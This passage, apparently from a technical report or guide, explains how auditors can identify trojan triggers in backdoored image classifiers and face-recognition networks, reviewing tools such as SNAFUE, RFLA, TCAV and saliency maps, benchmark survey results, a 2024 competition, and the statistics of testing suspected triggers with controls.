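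How well such a control works depends heavily on the setup. In the earlier work on generated patches, pasting in photographs of the target class gave an average confidence in that class of only 0.0024. In that work, the target classes were random, the patches covered about 6% of the image instead of 15%, and nobody had screened the patches for the best ones. An auditor therefore can't reuse a control figure from another experiment.

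The clothing experiment fits the worry about unseen details. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but the natural patches with the most similar embeddings almost never did. Either the search missed the right photographs or the synthetic patches relied on something that no photograph in the collection had. The result is also encouraging for finding trojans, because if ordinary objects rarely turn one class into an unrelated one, an object that does so reliably should stand out. But a 50% threshold is too high for this purpose, since it would exclude the fork, which works 30.8% of the time.

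Even a consistent set of photographs may not identify the trigger. When SNAFUE was used to find patches that would make a classifier mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another brown dog breed, several of the patches showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. Any of these features could have caused the error, and only further tests could determine which did.

### Matching a recovered pattern to something people wear

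SNAFUE compares embeddings because the trigger could appear anywhere in a picture. Face recognition systems usually align faces first, so a trigger such as sunglasses ends up in about the same place in each picture. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) therefore compare pixels in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*.

The experiment used 50 networks trained to recognise 1,283 people, each with a trojan that made the network identify anyone wearing a particular accessory as one chosen person. The triggers were sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and fake moustaches in various colours. Each network's training set of nearly 590,000 images included 500 poisoned ones, and the triggers worked 99% of the time on average.

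The search for the trigger starts with a raw pattern *v*, which the program adds to clean faces *x*. It minimises

L(*x* + *v*, *t*) + λ₁TV(*v*) + λ₂‖*v*‖₁,

averaged over 200 faces. L is the usual loss for target class *t*, TV is total variation, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the pattern, which discourages it from spreading over the whole image. The pattern doesn't have to look like anything a person could wear.

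To turn the raw pattern into an object, the researchers downloaded pictures of 50 accessories that were similar but not identical to the attackers', such as a different model of red sunglasses. The program slides each accessory over the raw pattern at several sizes to find the position where the pixels match best. It then puts the accessory in that position on test faces and ranks the accessories by how often the network gives the target identity.

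For 74% of the 50 networks, an accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five. Without the total-variation term, the figure was 66%. Brute force, which tries every accessory at many positions and sizes, reached 56%, nine networks fewer than the full method. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the collection reduced accuracy to 68% for the full method and 38% for brute force.

The method did worse on ten further networks whose trojans required two accessories at once, such as a hat and a bow tie. It named the right pair in its top five for only two of them, and brute force did so for none. Even so, the pairs the method found activated the trojan on 89% of faces on average. An accessory can evidently activate a trojan without being the one the attacker used, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the auditor has found the exact trigger.

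The researchers also tried to use the method to decide whether a network had a trojan at all. They ran the search for every identity and flagged the network if any accessory worked on more than 80% of faces. This caught 94% of the trojaned networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues suggest that the clean networks had picked up such weaknesses by accident. Whatever the reason, finding an object that fools a network is not enough to conclude that someone planted a trojan. (Their collection is also an easy one to search, because it contains a close match for every trigger.)

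### Testing a suspected object

If the search produces several photographs of forks, the auditor then needs to test whether forks cause the network to classify images as "cicada", using photographs that played no part in the search. SNAFUE keeps the 10 best of 300 patches based on their results on 50 photographs. Some of those patches will have done well partly by luck, so their success rate on the same photographs will be too high. The auditor should also count every result, including the failures. Casper and colleagues illustrated each of their copy/paste attacks with the six photographs, out of 50, on which it worked best. These examples show that a weakness exists, but not how often the attack works.

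A basic test is to paste cut-outs of several forks into a few hundred varied photographs, changing the position and size each time. If the trojan may have a source class, the auditor should test photographs of that class separately.

The test also needs controls, since any pasted object covers part of the picture and adds edges. The following invented numbers show how many of 200 photographs each model labels "cicada" after the auditor pastes in an object.

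| Pasted object | Suspect model | Clean reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Grey rectangle | 0 | 0 |
| Spoon | 3 | 0 |
| Plate | 4 | 0 |
| Cicada | 71 | 68 |
| Fork | 58 | 1 |

Pasting in a fork works on 29% of the photographs in the suspect model, with a 95% margin of about 6 points either way, and on almost none in the reference model. The grey rectangle result shows that covering part of the picture isn't responsible. The spoon is similar to the fork in shape and material, so its low count suggests that the network responds to forks in particular and not to shiny objects with handles. Pasting in a cicada works on both models, as it should.

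If the spoon had scored 50, the trigger would probably be something broader, such as cutlery. If the fork had also scored 55 in the reference model, the cause would probably be an association that many ImageNet networks learn, though both models could have the same trojan.

Recording every label, not only "cicada", is useful because a control object may itself be a trigger. In the network that Casper and colleagues used for the competition, spoons trigger "lawn mower", and an auditor who counted only "cicada" labels would miss this.

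The fork may still be the trigger even if the paste test fails. The network learned this trojan from whole photographs, where forks have natural lighting and usually lie on tables, so it may not respond to a cut-out pasted beside a dog. The auditor should therefore also test ordinary photographs that contain forks, and compare each with a photograph of a similar table without a fork, in case the network is responding to plates. The auditor can also edit the fork out of a photograph that the network labels "cicada". If this changes the label, but editing out an equally large piece of the plate doesn't, the fork is probably responsible.

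If the tests agree, the auditor has good evidence that forks cause the error, though whether someone planted it is a separate question.

### How many photographs to test

A trigger that doesn't always work can easily escape a small test. If it works on a share *p* of photographs, the probability that it fails on all of *n* independent ones is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For the fork, *p* is 0.308, so the probability that ten photographs all fail is 0.692¹⁰ ≈ 0.025. For the chair, the weakest trigger in the benchmark, *p* is 0.176 and the probability is 0.824¹⁰ ≈ 0.14. Using 20 photographs of chairs reduces the risk to about the same level as using ten of forks. The table also includes a hypothetical trigger that works 5% of the time.

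| Trigger | Success rate | All 10 fail | All 20 fail | Photographs needed for a risk below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 30.8% | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 9 |
| Chair | 17.6% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Imaginary weak trigger | 5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 59 |

The auditor won't know *p* in advance, but can use failed tests to estimate an upper bound on it. If a suspected trigger fails on all of *n* photographs, its success rate is probably below about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That bound is roughly 15% after 20 failures and roughly 1% after 300.

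These figures are valid only if the photographs are independent. Ten pictures of the same fork on the same table are closer to one test than to ten. The same is true of one cut-out fork pasted onto ten backgrounds, because the network may not respond to that particular fork. Using 20 different forks once each is better than using one fork 20 times.

If the trigger works, a few successes are enough to detect it. The classifier should label three or four of 20 chair photographs "coho salmon". If a clean model makes that mistake on one chair photograph in 1,000, the probability that it does so at least twice in 20 is about 0.0002. The auditor should estimate this error rate from a clean reference model, since it could be much higher for a related class.

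### When the target class is unknown

So far the auditor has known that the suspicious class was "cicada". At one minute per search, an auditor without that knowledge would need about 17 hours to cover all 1,000 classes and almost two years to cover all 999,000 source-target pairs.

False alarms increase too. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, one of which is the target of a trojan, and a test wrongly flags 1% of clean classes. The test will flag about 10 of the 999 clean classes, so even if it always catches the real target, a flagged class has only about a one-in-eleven chance of being the target. Testing every source-target pair at the same error rate gives almost 10,000 false alarms.

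An error rate of 1% may be optimistic. In the clothing experiment, one pair of classes out of 100 had a natural patch that succeeded at least 50% of the time in a network without a trojan. But among pairs of similar classes, the best patch reached that level in about one case in five. A looser rule that flags a pair if any patch works on any photograph would have flagged 4,999 of the 5,000 pairs.

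Ten false alarms are manageable because the auditor can retest each suspected object on new photographs, which removes most of the results that were due to luck. Retesting won't remove associations the network has really learned, however many photographs the auditor uses, so the follow-up also needs a reference model.

An auditor who suspects a universal trojan could also reconsider brute force, by pasting every natural patch into 50 photographs. This takes 13.3 million runs of the network, and each run gives the scores for all 1,000 classes at once. With SNAFUE's default settings, each synthetic patch takes 64 batches of 32 insertions, so 30 patches for each of 1,000 classes require about 61 million runs. The similarity search takes much less computation than brute force for one class, but not necessarily for all of them. However, brute force compares 265,457 patches with 1,000 classes,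 and a 1% error rate across those 265 million combinations would produce more than two million false alarms. It would need a very strict threshold, which a trigger as weak as the chair might not pass.

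## How often people identified the trigger

With RFLA-Perturb, the best single tool of 2023, people chose the right trigger 47% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. RFLA-Perturb is the version of the robust feature-level adversary that changes the activations inside BigGAN. When a survey pooled the pictures from all nine tools, people chose correctly 49% of the time. Casper and colleagues later called 49% the result of the best method, and it became the score to beat in the 2024 competition, but no single tool had achieved it.

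The researchers published a chart with a score for every tool and trojan. The table averages those scores over the four trojans of each type. "Target" means the tool visualised the score of the target class, and "inner" means it visualised neurons inside the network.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Everyday objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine combined | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
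| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Target CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Inner CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Target Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |

### What separates the better tools from the worse

People using the Fourier tools did no better than guessing. They identified the trigger 37% of the time with target CPPN, compared with 12% with target Fourier. Both methods maximise the same class score and differ mainly in how they represent the image, so CPPN's limits on the images it can produce probably explain the gap.

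TABOR's overall score of 18% overstates how well it worked. About 70% of the correct answers came from four trojans, three of them with style triggers, where its noisy images probably resembled the right option by chance. It scored 9% on triggers that were everyday objects.

RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen, SNAFUE and target CPPN did best, but twelve trojans are too few to rank these four. In a trojan-by-trojan comparison, RFLA-Perturb's 10-point lead over target CPPN is only about one standard error, while its 36-point lead over target Fourier is more than three standard errors.

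RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE did much better on everyday objects than on patches. This fits how they work, because they draw on BigGAN or collections of photographs, which both supply realistic objects. The survey may also have contributed to the gap, as its answer options were words when the trigger was an everyday object and pictures when it was a patch. But target CPPN did better on patches, so the answer options are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

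More reliable trojans were not easier to identify. The style triggers work on 82 to 100% of images, but people hardly ever recognised them. The everyday objects work on only 31 to 43% of images, yet they were the easiest triggers to identify with the best tools. An auditor therefore can't assume that the most dangerous trojans will be the easiest to identify.

The evidence against visualising inner neurons is weaker than it first appears. With CPPN, people identified the trigger 24% of the time from visualisations of inner neurons and 37% of the time from visualisations of the class score, a gap of 13 points with a standard error of about 8 across the trojans. The Fourier versions can't be used to compare the two because both were at chance. Some of the inner-neuron pictures were also blank grey images because the off-the-shelf code sometimes failed, according to *Benchmarking Interpretability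 Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper.

In the researchers' separate test of saliency maps on 100 images with a patch trigger, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the class score changes. Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small or very large features, and with sets of features that act together. Like other saliency methods, it needs an image that already contains the trigger.

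### Clear pictures of the wrong thing

In 26 of the 108 combinations of tool and trojan, no more than 5% of respondents chose the right answer. If everyone had guessed at random among the eight options, this would have happened about once, so many of the pictures must have looked more like one of the wrong options.

With RFLA-Perturb, 98% of people identified the fork trigger, but only 1% did with RFLA-Gen, although both tools use BigGAN. For the strawberry patch, 10% identified the trigger with RFLA-Perturb and 69% with RFLA-Gen. It isn't clear how much of these differences comes from the tools and how much from the particular run.

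A misleading picture can be worse for an auditor than static, because it can lead them to stop looking. If RFLA-Gen's pictures for "cicada" suggest some other object, the auditor should test that object on the model. If the test fails, they should return to the other tools.

### What combining the tools achieved

The combination had the highest average, but it led RFLA-Perturb by only 1.3 points. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 3 points from chance variation in who took the surveys alone. The combination did better than RFLA-Perturb on six trojans and worse on the other six.

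The next table compares the combination with the best single tool for each trojan. The last column gives CLIP's highest average confidence in the right answer with any tool.

| Trigger | Best single tool | People, best tool | People, all tools combined | CLIP, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Target CPPN | 97% | 70% | 15% |
| Clownfish | RFLA-Perturb | 93% | 73% | 90% |
| Green star | Target CPPN | 73% | 55% | 18% |
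| Strawberry | RFLA-Gen | 69% | 35% | 4% |
| Jaguar (style) | Target Fourier | 35% | 12% | 29% |
| Elephant skin (style) | RFLA-Gen | 43% | 4% | 22% |
| Jellybeans (style) | TABOR | 45% | 7% | 22% |
| Wood grain (style) | RFLA-Perturb | 26% | 7% | 2% |
| Fork | RFLA-Perturb | 98% | 88% | 5% |
| Apple | SNAFUE | 97% | 94% | 80% |
| Sandwich | RFLA-Gen | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Donut | RFLA-Gen | 86% | 45% | 15% |

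The combination never beat the best single tool, but it rarely failed completely. Excluding style triggers, its worst score was 35%, compared with 10% for RFLA-Perturb, 4% for SNAFUE and 1% for both RFLA-Gen and target CPPN. That is useful to an auditor, who doesn't know in advance which tool will work.

Pooling all the pictures in one question may be a poor way to combine tools, though. Respondents saw 90 pictures for each trojan, most of them from tools that had failed on it, and had to settle on one answer. An auditor can look at each tool's pictures separately, list the possible triggers, and test each one on the model. Someone who always chose the best tool's answer would score 72% across the twelve trojans, or 89% without the styles. Those figures are too optimistic, because the best tool is identified only after the results are known and because an auditor has no list of options to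 choose from. But they suggest that running several tools has more potential than a 1.3-point lead implies.

### People and CLIP as judges

Casper and colleagues report that people identified triggers better than CLIP did. Across the nine single tools, 29% of people's answers were right on average, while CLIP's average confidence in the right option was 13%, almost exactly what an even split across the options would give. CLIP's average was no higher than 21% with any tool.

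CLIP did well on a few triggers, including the sandwich and the clownfish, but missed others that almost everyone identified. With RFLA-Perturb's pictures, 98% of people chose "fork", but CLIP's confidence in "fork" never exceeded 5% with any tool.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Suppose one picture out of ten shows a clear fork and the other nine show nothing recognizable. People can base their answer on the clear one. But for most tools, the researchers averaged CLIP's confidence over all ten pictures, so CLIP could give the fork full confidence in the clear picture and still score only about 10%. A fairer test would have CLIP give one answer based on all ten pictures and count how often that answer is right.

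The researchers also tried to automate the description of SNAFUE's photographs, using examples from a classifier without planted trojans. A captioning model, BLIP, described each of ten photographs, and ChatGPT summarised what the captions had in common. This worked for patches that showed cats or young children. For black and white birds and for red cars, ChatGPT named the objects but missed some of their important qualities, and for parallel lines it found no common theme. The researchers judged that people were clearly better at this. But they used GPT-3.5, and models that can look at all the pictures directly have improved a lot since 2023. For a large audit, it makes sense to test a current model as the judge before paying for hundreds of human answers.

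### The 2024 competition

The competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024. RFLA-Gen2 won the survey and set a new record, so its average was above 49%. MIT CSAIL ranks FEUD second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. The text of the competition report gives no average for any of the four, and the report shows their scores for individual trojans only in a chart.

All the entrants, not only FEUD's, could tune their methods to the twelve public triggers, so the record may overstate how well those methods would do on triggers their designers have never seen.

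The ranking also mixes different kinds of evidence. The TextCAVs entry consisted of words, while the others consisted of pictures, with captions in FEUD's case. The word "fork" is easy to match to an option that says "fork", but for patches and styles, respondents had to match words to pictures. This may have lowered TextCAVs' results in the survey, but it wouldn't matter to an auditor who only wants a name to test.

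Casper and colleagues report that no entry dominated another. If they mean the survey scores, even the fourth-placed entry beat RFLA-Gen2 on at least one trojan, which is another reason to use more than one tool.

The competition page lists no results after March 2024. In their August 2024 paper on TextCAVs, Nicolson and colleagues mention the third-place finish but report no new survey. RFLA-Gen2 therefore holds the latest official record, although a paper that ran its own survey might not appear on that page.

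### Guessing the secret triggers

For the four secret triggers, the guesses came from the expert entrants themselves. The rules allowed them to use "any means necessary", including testing ideas on the model, but required them to submit code that reproduced their method. The table gives their answers, with the target class in brackets.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) | Correct |
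|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

The entrants got 15 of 20 guesses right without a list of options, which is encouraging. Four of the five named the chair, even though it is the weakest trigger in the network. But four triggers are too few to distinguish good methods from very good ones. A method with a 50% chance of identifying each trigger would still name all four in one attempt out of 16.

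Several of the wrong guesses are objects that resemble the target class or are associated with it. A barrel is shaped like a drum, and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag. These are the same kind of mistake as finding a cicada's wings instead of a fork. "Christmas tree" is closer to the right answer because it is also a plant that people put in a pot, and an auditor who tried similar objects might soon have found the trigger.

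SNAFUE's result suggests how much the multiple-choice format helps. In the 2023 survey, people who saw its photographs chose the right everyday object from a list 77% of the time. If naming an object without a list were equally easy, Hieu Minh Nguyen, who used SNAFUE in the competition, would have had about a 4% chance of getting at most one right. The comparison is rough because the competition had different triggers and Nguyen may have used different settings.

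Both entries with four correct answers compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which should help to avoid answers like "boxing gloves". The competition is weak evidence that the comparison helps, because two perfect scores assigned at random among the five entries would go to these two one time in ten.

### Why nobody could identify the styles

All four secret triggers were everyday objects, so the guesses don't show how well people identify style triggers. In the survey, the nine single tools averaged 14% on styles, barely above chance, and the combination scored 8%. The best average on styles was 27%, for TABOR's noise. After the competition, Casper and colleagues left open the possibilities that current tools can't show a style or that crowdworkers can't recognise one.

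The tools are probably at fault in at least some cases. With target CPPN's pictures, nobody chose elephant skin or wood grain, and only 1% chose jellybeans. If the pictures had shown a texture too vague to identify, a few people would presumably have guessed right by luck, so the scores of zero suggest that the pictures showed something else.

FEUD's captions point the same way, and poor answer options can't explain them because the captioning tool had no options. The dog in the jaguar caption was probably the target class. The plate of food and the birds on a branch that Moore and Shriver report for elephant skin and wood grain may be the target's usual surroundings, since those target classes are ice cream and a monkey that lives in trees. (A captioning tool may also prefer to name objects and ignore textures, which makes this evidence less conclusive.)

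RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen, SNAFUE and the adversarial patch had little chance of reproducing a style, because they change only a small part of a photograph. This can't be the full explanation, since feature visualisation and TABOR could both change the whole picture.

The second explanation could also be true. The wrong options resembled the right one, and elephant skin is hard to tell from other grey, wrinkled surfaces even in a good picture. The 2023 survey had no control for this, but a simple one would help. The researchers could restyle ordinary photographs with elephant skin and show them to people with the same eight options. If most people chose correctly, the low scores would be due to the tools. For now, an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in synthesised pictures has almost no evidence against a style trojan.

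## What happens when the auditor does not know what to look for

People in the 2023 survey knew there was a trigger to find and chose from eight options. An auditor with a downloaded model may not know whether it has a trojan. Several experiments from 2020 to 2023 show how much explanation tools depend on hints like those given in the survey. Most of the experiments tested saliency maps and TCAV, which are older than TextCAVs.

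### When an image already shows the trigger

The auditor's job is easiest if someone gives them an image that the model got absurdly wrong, such as a photograph of a dinner table labelled "cicada". The picture probably contains the trigger, and a saliency map might show where it is.

Casper and colleagues tested this on their ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19, an older convolutional network, with the same patch trojans. For each of 100 images with a patch trigger, they made a mask with a 1 for every pixel of the patch and a 0 elsewhere. They computed the correlation between the mask and the saliency map, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines in the picture without using the network.

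Although only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently, five of the six methods that alter parts of the image beat it on average. Only one of the gradient-based methods did, and it was the simplest, which maps the plain gradient of the class score. (The paper counts 16 methods but names only 15, of which nine use gradients.)

Correlation is a stricter measure than an auditor needs, because a map can correlate weakly with the trigger mask and still show where the trigger is. The patches cover about 8% of the image. A map that marked only a spot in the middle of the patch, covering a tenth of the patch's area, would have a correlation of about 0.30 with the mask, but anyone who saw it would look straight at the trigger.

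Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used a more practical measure. They planted trojans in 36 ImageNet models and tested seven saliency methods on 100 images per model. For each saliency map, a program drew a box around the most salient region and replaced the pixels inside it with those from the original, trigger-free image. The recovery rate is the share of images for which this restored the correct label. The table gives some results for a ResNet-50 whose trigger was a grey square in a random position.

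| Width of the square | Occlusion | LIME | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 92% | 98% | 85% |
| 40 pixels | 32% | 98% | 82% |
| 60 pixels | 15% | 69% | 87% |

LIME hides different parts of the image and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. It had the best recovery rate for 8 of the 18 models with a single target class, and for 14 of the 18 with eight target classes, but its boxes were often too large. When the triggers differed in shape and were in the corner, LIME restored the label every time, but the overlap between its box and the trigger was only 17 to 18% of their combined area. At that overlap, a box containing the whole trigger would be more than five times as large as the trigger. That is still good enough for an auditor who only wants to know where to look.

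The poor results for occlusion are surprising because it did best in Casper and colleagues' experiment, where the patches were 64 pixels wide and also in random positions. Occlusion covers part of the image with a window that moves in fixed steps, and Lin and colleagues think it fails when the window doesn't line up with the trigger. They used default settings and note that other settings might work better. The two experiments also scored the maps differently. An auditor should probably run occlusion with several window sizes and try LIME as well.

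None of this helps when the trigger is a style, which has no single location to mark, or when the auditor has only ordinary images, as most auditors of a downloaded model will.

### Signals that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined that harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted spurious signals, which are features that predict a label in the training data but have no real connection with the task. One of their tasks was to judge a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. They added each signal to the training images of one class, such as "pre-puberty". The three signals were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

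The labels in these images are correct, so this resembles a clean-label attack more than the relabelling in the 2023 benchmark. The result is much the same as a trojan, because adding the tag to another X-ray makes the model answer "pre-puberty". The researchers measure this with a spurious score. For a signal that goes with class *j*, they take images without the signal that the model does not assign to *j*, and add it:

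spurious score = (images now assigned to *j*) / (all images tested).

This score is an attack success rate that excludes images the model would have assigned to *j* anyway. A model counts as spurious if the score is above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every signal and every class. The four disclosed everyday-object trojans in the 2023 benchmark work on 31 to 43% of images, so they would fall between the two groups. These experiments therefore deal with strong rules, which should be easier to find than the fork.

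The researchers then compared explanations of the two kinds of model using three measures.

- The known-signal measure takes a spurious model and images that contain the signal. It compares the explanation with the correct one, which marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes ordinary images and compares the spurious model's explanations with a normal model's. A high value is bad, because an auditor who has only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
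- The false-alarm measure takes images that contain the signal and again compares the two models. A high value is bad here too, because the explanation looks much the same whether or not the model relies on the signal.

For saliency maps, the comparison uses a standard index of how similar two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The averages for the hand X-rays follow.

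| Signal and measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

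The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they mostly missed the blur. They also tended to mark the tag in clean models that didn't rely on it. An auditor whose map marks a tag should therefore make the same map for a clean reference model before drawing any conclusion.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but by their guide, 0.35 to 0.39 is weak similarity, so the two models' maps differed. Two normal models trained from different starting points might differ as much, but the tables don't include that comparison.

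Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a related problem with the index, which could hardly distinguish perfect explanations from worthless ones. In their test with artificial saliency maps for a simple shape classifier, maps that always marked the right place had a cause-for-concern value of 0.991, and maps of pure noise had 0.996.

### TCAV with and without the right concept

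The results for TCAV are clearer. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked six regions that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. Adebayo and colleagues computed TCAV scores for these six concepts and for the planted signals, training the linear classifier 100 times for each concept. They compared two sets of scores using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, with a 5% significance threshold.

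When the planted signal was tested as a concept, TCAV showed a significant difference between spurious and normal models for the tag and the stripes but not for the blur. When only the six medical concepts were compared, it showed no significant difference for any of the three signals. TCAV also didn't wrongly indicate that normal models relied on the signals, so it was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps.

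The paper reports whether these results were statistically significant but shows the TCAV scores only in charts. A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the scores were the same, especially with so few concepts. But the outcome is unsurprising, since TCAV tests one concept at a time. A model can learn to respond to a hospital tag without changing much in how it responds to wrists, so testing "wrist" is unlikely to reveal the tag.

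The test also missed the blur trigger, even though blur was one of the concepts tested and the model relied on it heavily. This kind of search can only find triggers on its list of concepts, and it can miss some of those too.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced each prediction. They rated how likely they would be to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

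| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Spurious model, no hint | Spurious model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

No explanation led people to reject the spurious model unless they had the hint, and then only TCAV did. The researchers limit this finding to visible signals such as the tag.

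Even without the hint, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With the influential images, people were just as wary of the normal model, so this may have been general suspicion. But with SmoothGrad and TCAV, they rated the normal model 4 and the spurious one 3, so they seem to have noticed something, though not enough to reject it.

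A rating of 3 could still be useful to an auditor if it led to further tests. The participants had to judge the model from what they saw and couldn't check a hunch by pasting a tag onto new images. But they had to say only whether they would recommend the model, which is easier than naming the signal because someone can distrust a model for the wrong reason.

### Traces that a program can find

Cardozo and colleagues wrote their paper partly as a reply. They asked whether explanations contain any information about an unknown signal, even if people can't see it. To find out, they replaced the person with a second classifier.

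For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They produced explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained the second classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from. The explainer divergence score is its accuracy on new images explained by the remaining 60 models. Guessing gives 50%. The name comes from information theory. An ideal classifier's average error, measured in bits, would equal

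1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of this ideal, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

The experiments used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted signal was a small square, a vertical stripe or random noise, and the table gives the range across all three. "Unrelated images" neither contain the signal nor belong to the class associated with it, so they come closest to what an auditor without any clue would have.

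| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 72–83% | 59–69% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 71–86% | 68–87% | 62–84% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 58–65% | 57–72% | 56–64% |

Explanations of ordinary images can contain a trace of a signal that is absent from those images, which counts against the idea that explanations are informative only when the signal is present. Concept-based explanations were the weakest source of this trace in five of the six tests. However, the tests used a method that predicts from a model's activations which concepts an image contains, rather than TCAV. This method produces only a few numbers per image, so its output has less room for a trace than a whole saliency map.

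The reply doesn't contradict the study of 200 people. Cardozo and colleagues themselves say that people often can't see the information their classifier uses. The classifier also had a large advantage, because it learned from 70 models with the same planted signal it later had to detect. The signal was unknown in the sense that the unrelated images didn't contain it, but the classifier had many examples of its effects. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't train such a classifier, and training 200 ImageNet models would be expensive even for an auditor who knows it.

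Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, avoided the need for examples of the fault. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 models on ImageNet with the same settings but different random seeds, and collected 24 abnormal ones, six of which had trojans. For each of 50 ordinary images, they made the same visualisation with every model and computed an anomaly score:

anomaly score = (average distance from the suspect model's picture to the 12 normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones).

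A model counted as detected if its average score was higher than that of all 12 normal models. Another normal model would pass this test by chance about one time in 13.

The methods were four kinds of saliency map, plus caricatures, which are synthesised pictures that show what a layer responds to in a given image. Caricatures detected all six trojaned models. Guided backpropagation detected four, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM detected three each, and integrated gradients detected one. A useless method would have about a 38% chance of detecting at least one of the six. None of the methods detected the three models trained without images of one class, or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

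The success of caricatures is encouraging because none of the 50 images contained a trigger. But three of the six attacks poisoned 30 to 50% of the training data, around a thousand times the share that Casper and colleagues used for each patch. The 12 normal models were also unusually similar to each other, which makes any abnormal model stand out. Denain and Steinhardt made the test easy on purpose, so that failing it would be stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Some results also depended on the network used to measure the distance between pictures. Guided backpropagation detected one to five of the trojaned models, depending on the network, while caricatures detected at least five with every network.

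They then tested whether images with the trigger had higher anomaly scores than images without it. For saliency maps, a random image with the trigger scored higher than a random image without it at least 94% of the time. This need not contradict Casper and colleagues' finding that most maps mark the patch badly, because a map can change noticeably when a trigger is present without matching the patch's outline. Most of the caricatures did much worse at this task, although they had been best at identifying the trojaned models.

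A high anomaly score or a confident prediction from a second classifier could give an auditor reason to inspect a model more closely, but neither identifies the trigger.

### Where a suspicion can come from

A concept test can only confirm or reject a suspicion the auditor already has. Adebayo and colleagues advise that the user must know the concept beforehand and test it against the class it is associated with. This mainly limits what an auditor can conclude from a negative result.

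Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a trojan, and a test catches 90% of triggers on its list and never raises a false alarm. If the list contains half of all plausible triggers, the test will miss a trojan 55% of the time. After a negative result, the probability of a trojan is

(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9) ≈ 0.058.

In this example, finding no trojan lowers the probability that the classifier contains one only from 10% to about 6%. The probability would fall to about 2% if the auditor's list covered 90% of plausible triggers, and to about 1% if the auditor knew exactly which trigger to test. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of plausible triggers a real list covers, but they illustrate why a longer list is worth having.

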